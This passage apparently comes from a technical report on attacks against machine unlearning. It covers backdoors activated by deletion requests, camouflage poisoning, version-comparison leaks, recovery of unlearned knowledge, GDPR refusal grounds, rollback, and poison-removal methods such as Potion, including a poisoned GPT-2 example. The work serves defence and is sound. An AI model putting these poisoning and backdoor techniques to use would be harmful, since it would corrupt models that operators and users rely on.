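| Backdoor strengthened by deleting ordinary photographs (UNCLEAN) | Training, unlearning | Uploads, an imitation model | Updated model's labels for the account's other uploads | Running those uploads through both versions | Poison uploaded from another account |
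| Backdoor removed after use (Song and colleagues) | All three | Uploads, an imitation model | First released model | Scanning every version and keeping the results | Triggers the scanners can't find |
| Altered or invented items | Unlearning | Queries or a similar model | Arrival of the request | Unlearning the stored copy | Harmful choices of genuine items |
| Harmful choice of genuine items | Unlearning | Right to delete many items, a substitute model | Updated model's errors | Comparison with random deletions | Errors on items nobody tests |
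| Useful images withdrawn later | Training, unlearning | Uploads, similar data | Accuracy after an approximate update | Accuracy test, then retraining | Small losses spread over many updates |
| Harmful corrections | Unlearning | Right to correct many items, knowledge of the model | Arrival of the new images | Screening, gradient outliers | Alterations that look typical of their class |
| Slow-down attack | Training, unlearning | Uploads, similar data | Frequency of retraining | Batches and fixed schedules | Delays caused by floods of queries |
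| Comparison of two versions | Post-unlearning | Answers or parameters from both | Often nowhere, since the queries look normal | Release test on deleted photographs | Better attacks than the one tested |
| Adaptive sequence of deletions | All three | Several releases, own deletions | Pattern of queries and deletions | Fewer releases, logs of linked accounts | Accounts with no visible link |
| Crafted requests to a language model | Unlearning | Right to submit text or names, often a similar model | Answers on unrelated subjects | Questions with common words, protected subjects | Words and subjects outside the test |
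| Recovery of unlearned knowledge | Post-unlearning | Parameters or paid fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning a copy before release | Other fine-tuning data |

Attacks on model behaviour that are prepared in advance usually become visible only after the operator has changed the model, so the best time to stop them is between unlearning and release.

### When an operator may refuse

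Article 17 of the GDPR lets a company refuse to erase personal data that it needs for one of these purposes:

- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation or a public task
- public health
- public-interest archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair
- legal claims.

Article 12 also allows a company to refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", for example because someone keeps repeating them. The company has to prove this. If it has reasonable doubts about who is asking, it can request more information.

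Damage to a model is not a listed ground for refusing a deletion request. A company might argue that a deletion would impair research or statistics, but a commercial photo classifier would be unlikely to qualify for that exception. If someone objects to processing that the company bases on its legitimate interests, the company can point to overriding grounds, and a serious security risk might count. The company might also argue that a request proven to be an attack is manifestly unfounded. Each argument needs evidence about the particular request, and a detector's score is weak evidence.

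Some of an attacker's uploads, such as pictures of random noise, may fall outside the law because they aren't about anyone, although a link to a named account could still make them personal data. California's privacy law is somewhat more lenient toward operators, since it lets a business keep data that it reasonably needs for security or to repair errors. That could justify keeping an image as evidence, but it doesn't clearly justify leaving the image's influence in a model.

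Operators rarely need to refuse a suspicious deletion request, however. The right to erasure doesn't entitle anyone to have their other uploads used for training. When an account asks to delete data that may be camouflage, the operator can carry out the request and leave the account's remaining uploads out of the next full training run. This also removes the poison, unless the attacker supplied it from another account.

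### Storage and delay

Stored training images let the operator check requests, retrain the model and investigate attacks. But the GDPR requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, and keeping a copy after deletion defeats the purpose of the request. The operator can reasonably compromise by storing images only while it uses them for training, then keeping just the log entries and test results. It has to finish its tests before deleting the images, because it can't re-examine camouflage images afterward. If it has good reason to expect legal action over an attack, the GDPR's exception for legal claims may let it keep the relevant images separately.

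Testing delays erasure, which the law requires to be prompt. Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay", and Article 12 gives a company one month to tell the person what it has done, with up to two more months for complex or numerous requests. Suppose the operator retrains monthly and each run takes four days. A request that arrives just after a run starts would wait about 34 days for the updated model. Retraining every two weeks would cut the longest wait to 18 days. It is unclear whether these deadlines apply to trained models as well as stored photographs, but an operator that promises unlearning should plan to meet them.

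### Why automatic rejection fails

Suppose a service receives 10,000 deletion requests, ten of them malicious. A detector that catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones will flag nine malicious requests and about 500 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged requests are malicious.

Automatic rejection would therefore deny deletion to about 500 people to stop nine attacks, and one attack would still get through. The company would also have to give each person its reasons and tell them how to complain. Attackers could use those reasons, or just the pattern of refusals, to improve their next attempt.

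For even half of the flagged requests to be malicious, the detector's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. Adding a second check with the original error rates would leave eight malicious requests and 25 honest ones if the two made mistakes independently. They probably wouldn't, because an unusual photograph can cause a false alarm in both.

The operator can instead use the detector to decide how to carry out a request. It could hold all 509 flagged requests for the next full retraining and leave those accounts' other uploads out of the training data. If each account had 200 other photographs, that would exclude about 100,000, or 1% of a collection of ten million. Honest users would still get their deletions on time, and the operator would not have to guess which users were lying. The operator should check how the exclusions affect rare classes. Staff can then investigate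 the few accounts with stronger evidence against them.

### Rolling back without restoring deleted data

Liu and colleagues mention rollback as a defence but don't describe how to do it. Restoring an old model also restores the influence of everything deleted since its release.

Suppose the company released version 2 in July, and version 3 in August after deleting another 200 photographs. Fifty of those were an attacker's camouflage, and staff then discover that the backdoor's trigger works. Returning to version 2 suppresses the backdoor, but it also brings back the influence of 150 photographs that honest people asked to delete. Version 2 also still contains the poison, which will take effect again when the company next deletes the camouflage.

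If the company must use version 2 for a few days, it should return only labels, without confidence scores, because a sudden rise in confidence could reveal which photographs people had deleted. Meanwhile, it should retrain without any deleted photographs and without anything else the attacker supplied. If retraining takes too long, it can repeat the 150 honest deletions on version 2 by an approximate method and delay the attacker's 50 until it has removed the poison. Once the new model passes its tests, the company should destroy both old versions.

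Recovery from a direct attack is simpler because the earlier model is not poisoned. The operator restores that model and repeats the whole batch of deletions using its own stored copies of the data. A rollback cannot undo a leak if someone has already learned information by comparing model versions. If the leak counts as a personal data breach, the GDPR may require the company to notify the regulator within 72 hours.

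An attack can stay dormant for months, so the operator has reason to keep old models for a long time, but doing so conflicts with the need to erase deleted photographs' influence. The operator can avoid most of this conflict by instead keeping the code, settings and a list of record numbers for each version, then rebuilding something close to an old version from the photographs it still holds. The operator of a sharded service can restart each affected shard from the last save before the attacker's first upload, provided no deleted photograph contributed to that save.

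Operators can also roll back partway through an update. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses gradient ascent to unlearn detected poison in models that summarise text. Every ten steps, it tests the model's summaries on 500 clean samples and restores the previous checkpoint if the score falls below 95% of the original. In its experiments, the score fell by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rollback rule protects summary quality, but it doesn't test whether the poison still works, and restoring a checkpoint undoes some of the unlearning. The operator should therefore test both summary quality and the poison's effect at every checkpoint.

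### Removing poison when all of it is known

If the operator has found every poison sample, full retraining removes their influence. Methods that need less computation have done worse for years. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) tried to correct 10,000 deliberately flipped labels and found that some methods helped but none fully restored the model's accuracy.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested poison that lowers overall accuracy. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with 750 poison images, with each method allowed ten passes over the data.

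| Action | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.7% |
| Retraining from scratch | 89.2% |
| Further training on the clean data | 87.7% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% |
| Gradient ascent on the poison | 10% |

Retraining did better than the approximate methods with the same amount of computation. Training only the last layers made the model worse than leaving the poison in, and gradient ascent reduced its accuracy to chance.

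The best method also depended on the attack and the model. Gradient ascent weakened targeted poison in the image classifier but lowered its accuracy by more than ten points. It was less useful on GPT-2, an older language model that the researchers had trained to misjudge film reviews containing the word "Disney". *MUBox* likewise found large differences between poison types. An operator should therefore test its cleaning method on the kind of poison it has found.

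Recovery should also include testing whether the attack still works after cleaning. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* presents a method intended partly for removing compromised data from security systems, and reports updates 82 times faster than standard influence-function unlearning. But it tests forgetting with membership inference, which can miss the poison's remaining influence.

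### Removing poison when only part of it is known

Operators will usually find only some of the poison. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* uses γ for the share they have identified, and notes that the task gets harder as γ falls. If an attacker planted 500 images and the operator finds 300, γ is 0.6 and retraining still uses the other 200. In Schoepf and Foster's experiments, 100 images were enough to plant a backdoor.

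Their method, Potion, changes the poisoned model directly. It estimates how important each parameter θᵢ is for the known poison, pᵢ, and for the training data as a whole, aᵢ. If pᵢ is more than α times aᵢ, it shrinks the parameter:

θᵢ ← θᵢ · min(aᵢ / pᵢ, 1)

A parameter that matters twenty times as much for the poison shrinks to a twentieth of its value. The undiscovered poison has little effect on aᵢ because it is a tiny part of the training data. The method doesn't train on those data again, so it doesn't reteach the model the trigger.

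The operator lowers α step by step until the model gives the attacker's label to the known poison only a fifth as often as before. The operator doesn't aim for zero, because the attacker's label may be correct for some of the images. Potion also measures the importance of parameters in a way that produces fewer extreme values, so it changes fewer parameters by mistake.

Schoepf and Foster tested a small patch of white pixels as the trigger on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 100, 500 or 1,000 poison images. The "healed" columns show how often the model correctly labelled pictures with the trigger, relative to a model retrained without the poison. The main results average over cases where the operator had found between 10% and 100% of the poison.

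| Method | Healed | Change in clean accuracy | Healed with one known poison image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 18.24% | 0 | 18.24% |
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.68% | +0.04 points | 19.49% |
| SSD, the method Potion builds on | 83.41% | −5.68 points | 18.24% |
| Potion | 93.72% | −1.41 points | 68.01% |

Retraining's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 points, because it works when all the poison is gone and often fails when some remains. These averages therefore don't show that Potion is better than retraining when the operator knows all the poison. Potion was also faster, taking 11 seconds with 500 poison images in CIFAR-10, compared with 141 for retraining.

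Potion is better suited to visible triggers with false labels than to the clean-label poison of Di and colleagues, because making the model reject correct labels would damage the model. Potion also doesn't meet the definition of exact unlearning, and operators shouldn't use it as proof that they have deleted someone's data.

A host without any training data can instead use a small set of new samples with the same kind of corruption, as Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) do in *Subtract the Corruption*. Their method builds on task arithmetic, in which one fine-tunes a copy of a model, measures how its parameters change, and subtracts a multiple of that change from the original. They report that it nearly eliminated backdoor triggers with little loss of accuracy. To make suitable samples, the host needs a good idea of what the trigger looks like.

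An operator that still has its training data could use Potion as a temporary repair and as a way to find the remaining poison. As the repair takes effect, the model should start classifying undiscovered poison images as their true class instead of the attacker's label. Schoepf and Foster treat this as a complication because it looks like a loss of accuracy. But the operator could run the old and repaired models on every training image labelled "dog", and have staff review those that only the old model classifies as dogs. This use needs testing, and some of the images will be ordinary dogs that the repair made the model misclassify. The operator can then retrain without the poison it has found. If the trigger still works in the retrained model, some poison remains and the search has to continue.
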